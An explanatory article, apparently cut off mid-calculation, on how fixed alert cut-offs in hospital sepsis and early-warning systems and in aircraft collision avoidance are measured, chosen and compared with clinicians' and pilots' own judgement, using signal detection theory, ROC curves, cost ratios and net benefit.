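# Fixed Alert Thresholds and Expert Judgement in Medicine and Aviation

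## How an alert works and how its accuracy is measured

An alert threshold, or cut-off, is a fixed value at which a monitoring system raises an alarm. The system combines its measurements into one number, called the score, such as a patient's risk of sepsis or the time until two aircraft collide. When the score passes the threshold, an alert appears and somebody has to decide how to respond. Hospitals and airlines depend on these alerts because the dangers are rare and develop quickly, and nobody can watch every patient or every nearby aircraft all the time.

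The person who gets an alert usually has evidence of their own. A nurse can see that a patient is grey and confused, and a pilot may have the other aircraft in view. Expert judgement is their interpretation of that evidence, which doctors call gestalt when it does not come from a formal score. How well a fixed cut-off helps them depends partly on how the alert is produced and partly on what "accurate" means for it.

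### From sensor to response

Sepsis is a runaway response to infection that damages the body's own organs, and treatment works better the earlier it starts. *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* (Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues, 2024) describes a sepsis alert called COMPOSER at two emergency departments in San Diego. Every hour, the software pulls each patient's latest vital signs and laboratory results from the electronic record, along with age, sex, existing illnesses and current medicines. A neural network turns these into a score for the risk that sepsis will begin within the next four hours. If the data look too unlike the cases the developers trained the network on, the software outputs "indeterminate" and sends no alert.

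The San Diego team set the cut-off at the value that would catch 80% of sepsis cases, which was 0.6 (Shashikumar, Mohammadi and colleagues, 2025, *Development and prospective implementation of a large language model based system*). When a patient's score is above the cut-off, an advisory appears the next time a nurse opens the patient's chart. It warns of severe sepsis and lists the main reasons for the score. The nurse can answer that she suspects no infection, that tests or treatment are already under way, or that she will notify a doctor immediately. The first answer silences the alert for that patient for eight hours, and either of the others silences it for twelve.

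A commercial rival, the Epic Sepsis Model, comes as part of a widely used electronic record. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, cite Epic's count of 731 hospitals using the second version in August 2025. The model gives every patient a new score between 0 and 100 every 15 minutes, and a higher score means a higher risk. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, point out that the score is not a probability, so a 25 does not mean a 25% chance of sepsis. Epic recommended 25 as the cut-off for a first evaluation, and each health system then picks its own.

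The cockpit alert comes from TCAS II, the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System, which the United States requires on airliners with more than 30 seats. The FAA, the American aviation regulator, explains how it works in its booklet on version 7.1. TCAS sends radio interrogations to the transponders of nearby aircraft, the same devices that answer air traffic control's radar. The replies give the other aircraft's distance, bearing and (usually) altitude, and successive replies give the closing speed. The score is tau, the distance divided by the closing speed, which is roughly the number of seconds until the two aircraft are closest.

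Suppose two airliners at 8,000 feet are closing at 480 knots. When they are 5.3 nautical miles apart, tau is 40 seconds and TCAS issues a traffic advisory. A voice calls "Traffic, traffic", and the pilots look for the other aircraft but stay on their assigned path. At 3.3 nautical miles, tau is 25 seconds and TCAS issues a resolution advisory, which tells the pilots to climb, descend or keep their vertical speed within a limit. A lower tau means more danger, so this alert comes when the score falls below the cut-off. For either advisory, the aircraft must also be close in altitude or soon to be. To choose between a climb and a descent, the software projects both manoeuvres and compares the vertical separation each would leave. If both aircraft carry TCAS II, the two units exchange messages so that one crew climbs while the other descends.

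A nurse can read the advisory, look at the patient and dismiss it. The designers of TCAS, however, assumed that a pilot begins the first manoeuvre within five seconds, which leaves little time to question the alert. The Flight Safety Foundation, a non-profit safety body, quotes official guidance under which a crew that does not respond to a resolution advisory "effectively takes responsibility for achieving safe separation".

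### Four outcomes and a worked example

A case is either dangerous or harmless, and the system either flags it or does not, so there are four possible outcomes. Flagging a dangerous case is a hit, and not flagging it is a miss. Flagging a harmless case is a false alarm, and not flagging it is a correct rejection.

Suppose a ward system screens 1,000 patients, 20 of whom have the condition. It flags 80% of those 20 and raises no alert for 90% of the others.

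| | Alert | No alert |
|---|---|---|
| Ill (20) | 16 hits | 4 misses |
| Not ill (980) | 98 false alarms | 882 correct rejections |

Sensitivity, or the hit rate, is the share of dangerous cases that the system flags. In this ward it flags 16 of 20, or 80%. Specificity is the share of harmless cases that it leaves unflagged, here 882 of 980, or 90%. The false-alarm rate is one minus the specificity, or 10%. The base rate is the share of all cases that are dangerous, here 2%. Nurses who answer these alerts care most about the positive predictive value, which is the share of alerts that are true. Of the 114 alerts, 16 are true, so the positive predictive value is 14%, and staff check about seven patients for every one they find ill.

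People often find that 14% surprisingly low for a system with such respectable sensitivity and specificity. The base rate explains it. An ill patient is eight times as likely as a well one to set off the alert (80% against 10%), but there are 49 well patients for every ill one, so the false alarms still win by about six to one. In general,

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × base rate) ÷ [sensitivity × base rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate)].

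If the base rate were 10%, the same system would have a positive predictive value of 47%. But 2% is realistic for hospital wards. Romero-Brufau, Huddleston and colleagues (2015), in *Why the C-statistic is not informative to evaluate early warning scores*, put the rate at which ward patients deteriorate at about 0.02 per patient per day. At that base rate, with a sensitivity of 99%, a drop in specificity from 99% to 96% halves the positive predictive value, from about 66% to about 33%. They also describe an 18-year-old blood donor who tested positive for HIV. The test had a sensitivity of almost 100% and a specificity of 99.5%, but only about 2 in 10,000 women like her had the virus, so the chance that she was infected was around 4%.

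Plain accuracy, the share of all cases the system classifies correctly, is close to useless at such base rates. The ward system classifies 898 of 1,000 patients correctly, fewer than the 980 that a system would get right if it never raised an alert.

All of these numbers also depend on what counts as a case. The Epic model scores a patient 96 times a day. Tuttle and colleagues distinguish between treating the whole hospital stay as one case and treating each score as a case, then checking whether sepsis followed within eight hours. Even if a patient eventually develops sepsis, most scores in a long stay are not followed by it within that time, so the base rate is lower when each score is a case, and the positive predictive value tends to be lower too.

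Someone also has to define what counts as dangerous, which is harder in the air than on a hospital ward. The FAA warns in a set of slides that a resolution advisory does not necessarily mean that a near collision has occurred, or even that the aircraft have broken the normal separation rules. An alert that follows the system's rule when nobody needed to act is called a nuisance alert. An analyst would count it as a hit when checking whether the alert followed the rule, but as a false alarm when checking whether there was danger.

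### Separating discrimination from the cut-off

Sensitivity and specificity describe a system at one cut-off. If the hospital lowers the cut-off, sensitivity rises and specificity falls, but the score is no better or worse at telling ill patients from well ones. Signal detection theory is the standard way to separate the effect of the cut-off from the score's ability to tell patients apart. It is best known for its use in experiments on faint lights and sounds, but O'Brien and Feldman, in *Signal Detection Theory and Methods for Evaluating Human Performance in Decision Tasks*, argue that it works just as well when the evidence is easy to perceive. For example, anyone can read the figure "5 feet 6 inches", but it could be the height of a man or a woman because the two ranges overlap. An operator faces the same problem when deciding from a temperature reading whether a cooling system is failing.

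Harmless and dangerous cases can be modelled as two bell curves on a line where the evidence of danger increases from left to right, with the curve for dangerous cases further to the right. Where the curves overlap, no rule can sort the cases without error. The measure of discrimination is d′ (pronounced "d-prime"), the distance between the two averages in standard deviations. When d′ is zero, the curves coincide and the evidence cannot distinguish dangerous cases from harmless ones.

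The cut-off is a vertical line through this picture, and everything to the right of it sets off the alert. A human judge also has such a line, called the criterion, which is the amount of evidence the person requires before calling a case dangerous. O'Brien and Feldman give the example of someone playing music while waiting for an important phone call. Her hearing is unchanged, but her criterion has moved to the left, so she gets up for sounds she would normally ignore and more often finds that the phone was not ringing.

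The hit rate and the false-alarm rate are the areas of the two curves to the right of the line, and from them one can work back to d′. Write z(p) for the point on a standard bell curve that has a share p of the curve below it. Put the average of the harmless cases at 0, the average of the dangerous cases at d′, and the cut-off at k. Then z(false-alarm rate) = −k and z(hit rate) = d′ − k. Subtracting the first from the second removes k:

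d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate).

For the ward system, d′ is 0.84 − (−1.28), or about 2.1. This calculation assumes that the two curves are equally wide. If they are not, the same score will give a different d′ at each cut-off, and the problem cannot be detected from a single pair of rates. O'Brien and Feldman describe one remedy, in which people rate their certainty on a six-step scale. This gives five criteria from one set of judgements.

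The ROC curve plots the hit rate against the false-alarm rate, with one point for each possible cut-off. The first three rows of this table are points on the curve for the ward score. The last row is for a better score, with a d′ of 3.

| Score and cut-off | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | True alerts | False alerts | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| d′ 2.1, lower cut-off | 90% | 20% | 18 | 196 | 8% |
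| d′ 2.1, original cut-off | 80% | 10% | 16 | 98 | 14% |
| d′ 2.1, higher cut-off | 53% | 2% | 11 | 20 | 35% |
| d′ 3.0 | 80% | 1.5% | 16 | 15 | 51% |

Changing the cut-off only moves the system along its own curve. The hospital can detect two more ill patients but get 98 more false alarms, or it can remove most of the false alarms but miss five more ill patients. Which is better depends on how serious each kind of error is. Only better discrimination, which puts the system on a higher curve, cuts the false alarms from 98 to 15 with no extra misses. The same trade-off applies to collision warnings in the cockpit. According to the FAA, longer warning times protect more airspace around the aircraft but can also produce more unnecessary advisories. In the late 1960s and early 1970s, several manufacturers built collision-avoidance devices that worked properly in staged tests, but the FAA and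 the airlines concluded that the devices would give so many needless alarms near busy airports that crews would stop believing them.

The area under the ROC curve, or AUC, summarises discrimination as the chance that a randomly chosen dangerous case scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. With bell curves of equal width, a d′ of 2.1 corresponds to an AUC of about 0.93 and a d′ of 3 to about 0.98. The AUC does not depend on the base rate, and it includes cut-offs that no hospital would use. Romero-Brufau and colleagues show how this can mislead by comparing two sample scores whose ROC curves cross. The one with the higher AUC (0.93 against 0.88) has a positive predictive value of only 11% at a sensitivity of 85%. The other reaches 30% at a sensitivity of 70%, and they judge it more manageable on a ward.

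### Lost information and lost skill

At a cut-off of 0.6, scores of 0.61 and 0.95 trigger the same advisory in San Diego, and scores of 0.59 and 0.05 trigger none. The computer has the score, but the nurse sees only whether there is an advisory, so she can't use the difference between 0.61 and 0.95 even when it would help. The hospital could restore this information by showing the score on the screen.

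A nurse who has spent years responding to advisories might become worse at spotting sepsis by herself, and showing her the score would not restore that skill. Fixed cut-offs therefore raise two questions, which could easily have different answers. The first is whether the cut-off discards information that an expert could have used, and the second is whether working with such alerts weakens the expert's own discrimination.

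The second question requires d′, because a hit rate can fall without any loss of skill. Suppose a nurse judging patients without any alert used to catch 80% of the ill ones with a false-alarm rate of 10%, and now catches 53% with a false-alarm rate of 2%. She misses many more patients, but her d′ is still 2.1. She has raised her criterion, perhaps because she trusts the software to catch the rest. If instead she now catches 70% and her false-alarm rate is still 10%, her d′ has dropped to 1.8, and she has become worse at telling ill patients from well ones. Either change could harm patients, but telling her to speak up sooner might correct the raised criterion and would not restore her d′.

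## How a cut-off is chosen

Lowering a cut-off catches more dangerous cases but produces more needless alerts, so whoever sets it has to decide how many needless alerts one extra catch is worth. If the score is a probability and they can put a number on the harm of a missed case and of a needless alert, they can calculate the best cut-off with simple algebra. Hospitals rarely have those numbers, and most choose their cut-offs in other ways.

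### Weighing a needless alert against a miss

Suppose a patient has a probability p of being dangerously ill. An alert will be needless with probability 1 − p, so the expected cost of alerting is (1 − p) × C(false alert). The expected cost of staying silent is p × C(miss). Alerting is the cheaper choice when p × C(miss) is larger than (1 − p) × C(false alert), and the two are equal when p reaches

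t = C(false alert) ÷ [C(false alert) + C(miss)].

This t is the best cut-off. The costs can be measured in money, minutes or harm, because only their ratio matters. C(miss) is the harm that a timely alert would have prevented, minus the cost of responding to the alert. If nothing could have saved the patient, the outcome adds nothing to C(miss), however bad it is.

The Advanced Alert Monitor, a hospital system, estimates every hour the risk that a patient will deteriorate within the next 12 hours. It raises an alert when the risk is above 5% (Schuler, Bhardwaj and Liu, 2020, *Performance metrics for intervention-triggering prediction models do not reflect an expected reduction*). Setting t to 0.05 in the formula gives C(miss) = 19 × C(false alert), so anyone who alerts at 5% is implicitly treating a missed deterioration as 19 times as bad as a needless alert. A cut-off of 1% implies a ratio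 of 99, and a cut-off of 50% implies that the two errors are equally bad. These ratios are correct only if the estimated probabilities are accurate. If only 2% of the patients with a stated risk of 5% go on to deteriorate, the real ratio is 49.

Many scores are not probabilities, and for those it helps to write the same rule in terms of the evidence. The likelihood ratio of a score is how much more common that score is among dangerous cases than among harmless ones. The system should alert when

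likelihood ratio ≥ [C(false alert) ÷ C(miss)] × [(1 − base rate) ÷ base rate].

With a cost ratio of 19, the right-hand side is 49 ÷ 19, or about 2.6, at a base rate of 2%, and 9 ÷ 19, or about 0.5, at a base rate of 10%. For the example ward score with a d′ of 2.1, the best cut-off at the lower base rate would catch about 73% of ill patients with a false-alarm rate of 7%. At the higher base rate, it would catch 92% with a false-alarm rate of 24%. The best cut-off differs this much even though the costs and the score's discrimination are the same in both wards. A cut-off on a raw score therefore has to be changed when the base rate changes, while a cut-off on an accurate probability can stay the same because the probability already includes the base rate.

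Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer applied this reasoning to treatment in *The Threshold Approach to Clinical Decision Making* (1980). A doctor who is unsure whether a patient has a disease should treat when the probability is above harm ÷ (harm + benefit), where harm and benefit are the effects of treating a patient without the disease and a patient with it, respectively. They then added the option of testing first, which replaces the single threshold with two.

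Suppose the benefit of treatment is 19 times the harm, which puts the treatment threshold at 5%, and a free and harmless test has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%. Below a probability of about 0.65%, even a positive result would leave the patient under 5%, so the doctor should neither test nor treat. Above about 19%, even a negative result would leave the patient over 5%, so the doctor should treat straight away. Testing is useful only between these two probabilities. Most hospital alerts prompt a check of this sort rather than treatment, and a needless check might take a nurse five minutes, which is a good reason to set alerts lower than the point at which a doctor would start antibiotics.

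### Net benefit

The same cost ratio lets a hospital compare whole alert systems. Net benefit, a measure that Andrew Vickers and Elena Elkin proposed in 2006, counts the true alerts and subtracts the false ones after shrinking them by the cost ratio:

net benefit = (true alerts ÷ n) − (false alerts ÷ n) × t ÷ (1 − t),

where n is the number of patients. At a t of 5%, each false alert cancels one nineteenth of a true one. The example ward, with 20 ill patients in 1,000, had 16 true alerts and 98 false ones, so its net benefit is 16 − 98 ÷ 19, or 10.8 per 1,000 patients. That is as good as catching about 11 ill patients with no false alerts at all. The last three columns of the table give the net benefit per 1,000 patients under different views of how bad a miss is.

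| Cut-off | True alerts | False alerts | If a miss costs 4 times as much as a false alert | If 19 times | If 99 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher | 11 | 20 | 6.0 | 9.9 | 10.8 |
| Original | 16 | 98 | −8.5 | 10.8 | 15.0 |
| Lower | 18 | 196 | −31.0 | 7.7 | 16.0 |
| Alert on everyone | 20 | 980 | −225.0 | −31.6 | 10.1 |

Each of the ward's three cut-offs is the best one under some view of how much worse a miss is than a false alert. If a miss is only four times as bad, the original and lower cut-offs are worse than having no alerts at all. A cut-off's net benefit is above zero only if its positive predictive value is higher than t.

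Net benefit counts every true alert in full, which can overstate the value of the alerts. Schuler and colleagues point out that the number of true alerts is only an upper limit on the number of bad outcomes the alerts could prevent. They imagine two models that each correctly flag 100 patients. If one flags patients who would respond to treatment and the other flags patients who are too ill to be helped, the first is far more useful, although both have the same sensitivity.

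### Expert opinion, workload and habit

The designers of ACAS X, the successor to TCAS, wrote penalties for alerts into its logic, but hospitals have usually chosen cut-offs in other ways. The oldest is to ask experts. In 1990, Liverpool Hospital in New South Wales introduced a medical emergency team of intensive-care staff whom ward nurses could call to a deteriorating patient. *Development of a Business Intelligence Tool* (Bailey, 2012) lists among the calling criteria a systolic blood pressure below 100 or above 200, a breathing rate below 10 or above 30, and a change in consciousness. Any one of these was enough to call the team. The limits came from expert opinion, and most hospitals that copied the idea set their own limits the same way.

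The automatic alert at Bailey's own hospital, Northeast Georgia Medical Center, used a blood pressure below 90 and a breathing rate above 24, along with limits for heart rate, oxygen and temperature. Each limit looks sensible by itself, but together they set off 70 to 80 alerts a day, while one or two patients a day became ill enough to need the emergency team, intensive care or resuscitation.

A cut-off can also be based on how many alerts the staff can handle. *Prospective evaluation of an automated method to identify patients with severe sepsis* (Brown, Jones and colleagues, 2016) describes a sepsis alert at Intermountain Medical Center in Utah. Clinicians there wanted it to catch 80% of cases with fewer than 15 false alerts a day, and the team chose a cut-off of 0.05. (The scores were not reliable probabilities, so this does not imply that a missed case was considered 19 times as bad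 as a false alert.) Over 15 months, the alert caught 76% of the septic patients in the emergency department, with about 10 false alerts a day. A cut-off of 0.026 would have caught 85%, with 15 false alerts a day. That would have meant roughly 2,400 more false alerts over the whole period to catch about 31 more septic patients, or nearly 80 for each. Whether the lower cut-off would have been better depends on how much worse a missed case is than a false alert, which a daily limit does not take into account.

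Romero-Brufau and colleagues also suggest adjusting the cut-off according to the number of alerts it produces. They warn that too many alerts tire the staff, while too few leave them unfamiliar with how to respond.

Researchers can also estimate a cut-off from what doctors already do. A 2013 American guideline recommended statins, which lower cholesterol, for many people whose calculated risk of a heart attack or stroke over ten years was at least 7.5%. By the cost formula, this cut-off implies that a missed chance to prescribe is about 12 times as bad as a needless prescription. In *Learning decision thresholds for risk stratification models from aggregate clinician behavior* (2021), Birju Patel, Ethan Steinberg and colleagues used real prescribing decisions to estimate the risk at which doctors start to prescribe. A hospital can compare a proposed cut-off with this estimate, which draws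 on many doctors' judgement of how bad each error is without asking them to name a number. However, the estimate can't show that the doctors are right. If they prescribe too rarely, the cut-off learned from them will be too high.

### What a national cut-off costs

England's health service has required every acute hospital to use the National Early Warning Score 2 (NEWS2) for adults since 2019. The score adds up points for six physiological measurements, such as pulse and breathing rate. The Royal College of Physicians recommends an urgent review at a score of 5 or more, and a review by a team with critical-care skills at 7 or more.

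Pankhurst, Sapey and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation of NEWS2 response thresholds in a retrospective observational study*, estimated the effect of using the 5-point cut-off at a large Birmingham hospital. They used about 100,000 admissions over nine months, when the hospital recorded NEWS2 but still sent alerts based on an older score. The outcome was death or an unplanned move to intensive care within 24 hours. They excluded patients with a decision not to attempt resuscitation, who accounted for 88% of the deaths outside intensive care. Among the remaining patients, the outcome occurred on only 0.22% of patient-days.

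When only the first score of each day was counted, a cut-off of 5 had a sensitivity of 0.46, and staff would have had to assess 52 patients for each true case. But nurses recorded a score four or five times a day, and when every score is counted, the same cut-off produces 37.6 alerts per 100 patients per day. If each response took an hour, these alerts would occupy 7.8 full-time clinicians per 100 patients, or 2.6 if staff responded to each patient only once a day.

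Around the current cut-offs, each 0.1 gain in sensitivity doubled the number of alerts from the first daily scores and multiplied the number of patients assessed per true case by 1.5. The last few alerts are also worse than the average of 52 suggests. According to Pankhurst and colleagues' figures, lowering the cut-off from 6 to 5 added 6,541 alerts and caught 52 more deteriorations, or about 125 needless reviews for each extra deterioration caught. This change is worthwhile only if a miss is at least 125 times as harmful as a needless review.

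It might be, since some of these patients die. Pankhurst and colleagues explain that nobody can calculate the best cut-off, because the formula requires both the number of lives the responses save and what they cost, and there is little evidence on the lives saved and no consistent account of the costs. They also worry that the reviews would take clinicians away from patients whom staff have found in other ways. Those other ways matter a great deal, because the cut-off misses more than half of the patients it is meant to detect.

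### When a cut-off travels between hospitals

Epic released the first version of its sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital, 7% of which involved sepsis. The model's AUC was 0.63, compared with 0.76 to 0.83 in Epic's documentation, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*. At Michigan's cut-off of 6, which was within the range Epic suggested, the model detected 33% of sepsis cases and had a specificity of 83%. It would therefore flag about 18% of stays, and about one in eight of those would involve sepsis.

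Part of the disagreement was over what counts as sepsis. In Michigan Medicine's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers says Epic's analysis was not wrong but defined sepsis by billing codes alone, which he considers imprecise and not clinically meaningful.

In 2022 Epic released a second version, which each health system can retrain on its own patients. More than 100 organisations were still using the original in August 2025. In a 2026 evaluation, Wong and colleagues tested the new version on 227,091 hospital visits in four American health systems, and it did better than the old one in all four. To compare the health systems, they found the cut-off in each that would catch 60% of sepsis cases.

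| Health system | Patients with sepsis | Cut-off for 60% sensitivity | False-alarm rate | Positive predictive value | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 4.1% | 14 | 17% | 13% | 0.82 |
| Oregon Health & Science | 6.4% | 29 | 12% | 26% | 0.85 |
| Emory | 3.5% | 37 | 6% | 25% | 0.90 |
| MetroHealth | 1.8% | 35 | 4% | 20% | 0.92 |

If Michigan used Emory's cut-off of 37, it would catch fewer than 60% of its cases, and if Emory used Michigan's 14, it would get many more alerts. These differences remain even though every system had retrained the model on its own patients. Changing the cut-off wouldn't make the model perform equally well across systems, because the AUC also differs. Wong and colleagues think the model is better at detecting sepsis that patients already have on arrival than sepsis that develops during a complicated stay, and the Michigan and Oregon hospitals are referral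 centres with many complicated stays. Michigan's 60% also excludes the 30% of its septic patients who met the definition within the first hour without a blood count, when the model has no reliable score. If they were included, the alert would catch about 42% of cases.

The same problem appears within a single health system. Tuttle and colleagues applied Epic's suggested starting cut-off of 25 to patients at three hospitals around Boston, using the version of the model without local training. The cut-off had a sensitivity of 35% and a specificity of 99% in patients under 34, compared with 67% and 68% in those over 69. About 23% of the young patients it flagged had sepsis, compared with 14% of the older ones, so a score above 25 seems to mean a higher risk in a young patient. A hospital that wanted to alert at the same risk for everyone would probably need a lower cut-off for the young.

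Silencing repeat alerts, as the San Diego hospitals do, is a common way to make a low cut-off bearable. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated an eight-hour silence after each alert, the AUC for individual scores fell from 0.62 to 0.53, barely better than chance. They think false alerts early in a stay silenced later alerts that would have been true.

Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, looked for the cut-off that best balanced the sensitivity and specificity of a locally trained model in the nine hospitals of Mass General Brigham. It was 9 for all patients and 18 for those admitted through the emergency department. Choosing a cut-off this way relies on an assumption about how much worse a miss is than a false alert. If "best balanced" means the highest sum of sensitivity and specificity, as it usually does,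 the rule is to alert whenever the likelihood ratio is above 1. This implies that a miss is 33 times as bad as a false alert for all patients, 2.9% of whom had sepsis, but only 9 times as bad for emergency admissions, 10% of whom had it. It's hard to see why sepsis would matter less in patients who are ill enough to be admitted.

Dutta and colleagues also calculated net benefit and found that the model was useful only at low values of t. Its positive predictive value did not exceed 50% at any cut-off, so a hospital that considered the two errors equally bad would have no use for it.

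### The case for keeping it fixed

One reason to use a fixed cut-off, rather than let staff decide case by case how much risk calls for action, is consistency. A fixed cut-off gives the same result for the same measurements on a quiet morning and at the end of a night shift. Brown and colleagues have some evidence on this, because triage nurses at the Utah hospital also screened for sepsis, with prompts from the computer. From month to month, the nurses' sensitivity ranged from 38% to 71% and the alert's from 64% to 89%. Chance alone could produce variation of that size in both, because there were only about 23 septic patients a month. The false-alarm rates are more convincing because they are based on about 6,000 patients a month. The nurses' rate ranged from 2.3% to 4.1%, well beyond what chance would produce, while the alert's stayed between 4.2% and 5.6%.

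Fixed cut-offs are also easy to audit. Pankhurst and colleagues could use stored records to calculate how every possible NEWS2 cut-off would have performed on more than 250,000 patient-days. Nobody can redo nine months of nurses' impressions using a slightly different criterion. Fixed cut-offs are fast too, which matters most when there is no time to weigh the consequences, as when pilots are 25 seconds from a possible collision.

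The consequences of errors and the base rates differ between settings, so applying the same rule everywhere can produce inconsistent care. The same measurement can also be more informative in one department than in another. *Service-Specific Heterogeneity in Sepsis Variable Significance and Machine Learning Model Performance* reports that 95% of the clinical variables had a statistically significant association with sepsis in a hospital's emergency department, but only 38% did in its intensive care unit. Sepsis scores with fixed rules were worse at distinguishing patients with sepsis from those without it in departments where the scores' variables were less informative.

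This is a strong objection to using one cut-off for every hospital, but a much weaker objection to each hospital having its own fixed cut-off. Consistency and audit require every nurse on a ward to use the same written cut-off, but they don't require hospitals in Birmingham and Boston to share one. A hospital does need enough cases to set its own cut-off. With 50 sepsis cases a year, it can measure a sensitivity of 60% only to within about 14 percentage points either way, so it may adjust its cut-off in response to random variation. A local cut-off also doesn't adjust when the consequences of an alert change from hour to hour. A needless review disrupts other patients' care more when one nurse is covering the ward at night than when four are on duty, but the alert comes at the same score in both cases.

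## What is lost when a score becomes a yes-or-no alert

Turning a score into an alert always discards information, because many different scores produce the same alert. Whether this does harm depends on what the recipient could have done with the score. Sometimes they could have done nothing, and then a fixed cut-off is as good as any other rule.

### When a cut-off loses nothing

Suppose a nurse can only check a patient or carry on, and the score is the only evidence anyone has. Suppose also that the harm from a needless check is the same for every patient, as is the harm from a missed case, and that the score is a calibrated probability, so 5% of patients with a score of 5% turn out to be ill.

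As a patient's risk p rises, the expected cost of checking falls linearly and the expected cost of carrying on rises linearly, so the two lines cross only once, at the threshold t in the cost formula. Checking has the lower expected cost for every patient above t and the higher expected cost for every patient below it. The nurse only needs to know whether the patient's risk is above or below t, which the alert shows.

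*On the Interpretability of Conditional Probability Estimates in the Agnostic Setting* (Gao, Parameswaran and Peng, 2015) proves this for a calibrated score that is the only source of information. *Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers* (Perez-Lebel, Varoquaux and colleagues, 2025) extends the result to scores that are not accurate probabilities. As long as the real risk never falls when the score rises, a hospital loses nothing by setting its cut-off at the score where the real risk reaches t.

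Perez-Lebel and colleagues also show that the harm from a decision on the wrong side of the cut-off is proportional to how far the patient's risk is from the cut-off. With a cut-off of 5%, a miss is 19 times as bad as a needless check. The harm for each of three patients is as follows.

| Patient's risk | Alert? | Expected cost of doing the opposite, in needless checks |
|---|---|---|
| 4.9% | No | 0.02 |
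| 5.1% | Yes | 0.02 |
| 60% | Yes | 11 |

Cut-offs are often criticised for separating people who are almost identical, but this matters little when the choice is between two actions. Altman and Royston (2006) make the criticism in *The cost of dichotomising continuous variables*, about medical research, where people just either side of a cut-off come out looking very different. Patients at 4.9% and 5.1% get different treatment, but swapping their treatments would do almost no harm. The shared alert for patients at 5.1% and 60% is more worrying, because a wrong decision about the second is 550 times as harmful. But sharing an alert does no harm while the nurse can only check or carry on, since both patients need a check.

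### What the receiver could have done with the score

Doctors and nurses usually have more than two options. In the earlier example of a free test, the doctor should test patients whose risk is between about 0.65% and 19%, and treat those above 19% straight away. The patients at 4.9% and 5.1% both need the test, but a single alert at 5% flags only the second. It also gives the same alert for the patient at 60%, who needs treatment.

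*Rational use of Xpert testing in patients with presumptive TB* describes two HIV patients in Uganda with suspected tuberculosis. One needed the Xpert test before any treatment, and the other's risk was high enough to treat without it. Two cut-offs are enough to separate doing nothing, testing and treating. In general, if the expected loss from each action is linear in the probability p, then k actions need at most k − 1 cut-offs. TCAS, the collision-avoidance system used in aircraft, has two cut-offs, one for each type of advisory.

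A nurse deciding whom to see first has to rank the patients, which is harder when she sees only alerts. If two patients, one with a 5.1% chance of being ill and the other with a 60% chance, both set off alerts and she has time for only one, choosing at random would take her to an ill patient about 33% of the time. If she could see the scores, she could choose the patient at higher risk, and that figure would rise to 60%.

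The harm of a wrong decision also varies between patients. Wynants, van Smeden and colleagues (2019), in *Three myths about risk thresholds for prediction models*, calculate a cut-off for a model that estimates the risk that an ovarian tumour is cancerous. They put the chance of death or severe illness at 95% if doctors miss a cancer, 15% if they treat it and 5% if they operate on a benign tumour. Treating a cancer therefore lowers that chance by 80 percentage points and a needless operation raises it by 5, so the cut-off is 5 ÷ (5 + 80), or about 6%. For a woman who considers a needless operation four times as bad, it would be 20 ÷ (20 + 80), or 20%. If she knows only that her risk is above 6%, she can't tell whether it is 8%, in which case she should decline the operation by her own cut-off, or 50%. Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, add this kind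 of personal weighting to Pauker and Kassirer's formula.

If designers know in advance how the harm from a false or missed alert varies between cases, they can set several cut-offs. *Regret in Treatment Choice when Welfare Varies with an Uncertain Event* (2025) cites advice on bowel cancer screening that implies a higher cut-off for people aged 76 to 85 than for those aged 50 to 75. Useful information is still lost when only the person receiving the alert knows how harmful an error would be. For example, a needless climb is riskier in an aircraft with a failing engine, and the collision-avoidance software might have no information about the engine.

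The most important reason to show a nurse the score is probably that she nearly always has evidence of her own about the patient. Patients with the same score can have very different real risks, and Perez-Lebel and colleagues call the loss from treating them alike "grouping loss". A nurse who looks at the patient can remove some of this loss, which a better cut-off can't do, but she needs to know how strong the evidence from the score is.

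Suppose the patients at 5.1% and 60% both look well to the nurse, and ill patients look this well only a fifth as often as healthy ones. If her impression is independent of the score among ill patients and among healthy ones, she should divide each patient's odds of illness by five. This reduces the first patient's risk to 1.1% and the second's to 23%, so she should check only the second. But if she sees only an alert for each patient and knows that 14% of alerts are true, she will estimate both risks at about 3% and check neither patient.

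Information is lost in the same way when there is no alert. If a patient's appearance multiplies the odds of illness by ten, a risk of 4.9% rises to 34%, but a risk of 0.1% rises to only 1%. The size of the loss depends on how good the person and the alert each are. Meyer and Kuchar (2020), in *Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids*, put the best combined d′ at about 1.3 when the person and the alert each have a d′ of 1, compared with 1.4 if the person could use the full score.

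### Measuring the loss

If half of the cases are dangerous and a score has a d′ of 1, a cut-off midway between the average scores of the dangerous and safe cases gives a hit rate of 69% and a false-alarm rate of 31%.

The score's AUC is 0.76, which is the area under a standard bell curve to the left of d′ ÷ √2. The alert has only one point on the ROC curve, joined to the two corners by straight lines. The area under those lines is (sensitivity + specificity) ÷ 2, or 0.69. The AUC falls because the alert can't distinguish a dangerous case from a harmless one when both set it off or neither does, and each of these ties counts as half a success. For the example ward score with a d′ of 2.1, the AUC falls from 0.93 to 0.85 at the original cut-off.

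Information theory measures the loss in bits. One bit is the uncertainty about a fair coin toss, which is also the uncertainty about each case here before there is a score. After an alert the probability of danger is 69%, and without one it is 31%. Either way, the remaining uncertainty is

−(0.69 × log₂ 0.69) − (0.31 × log₂ 0.31) ≈ 0.89 bits,

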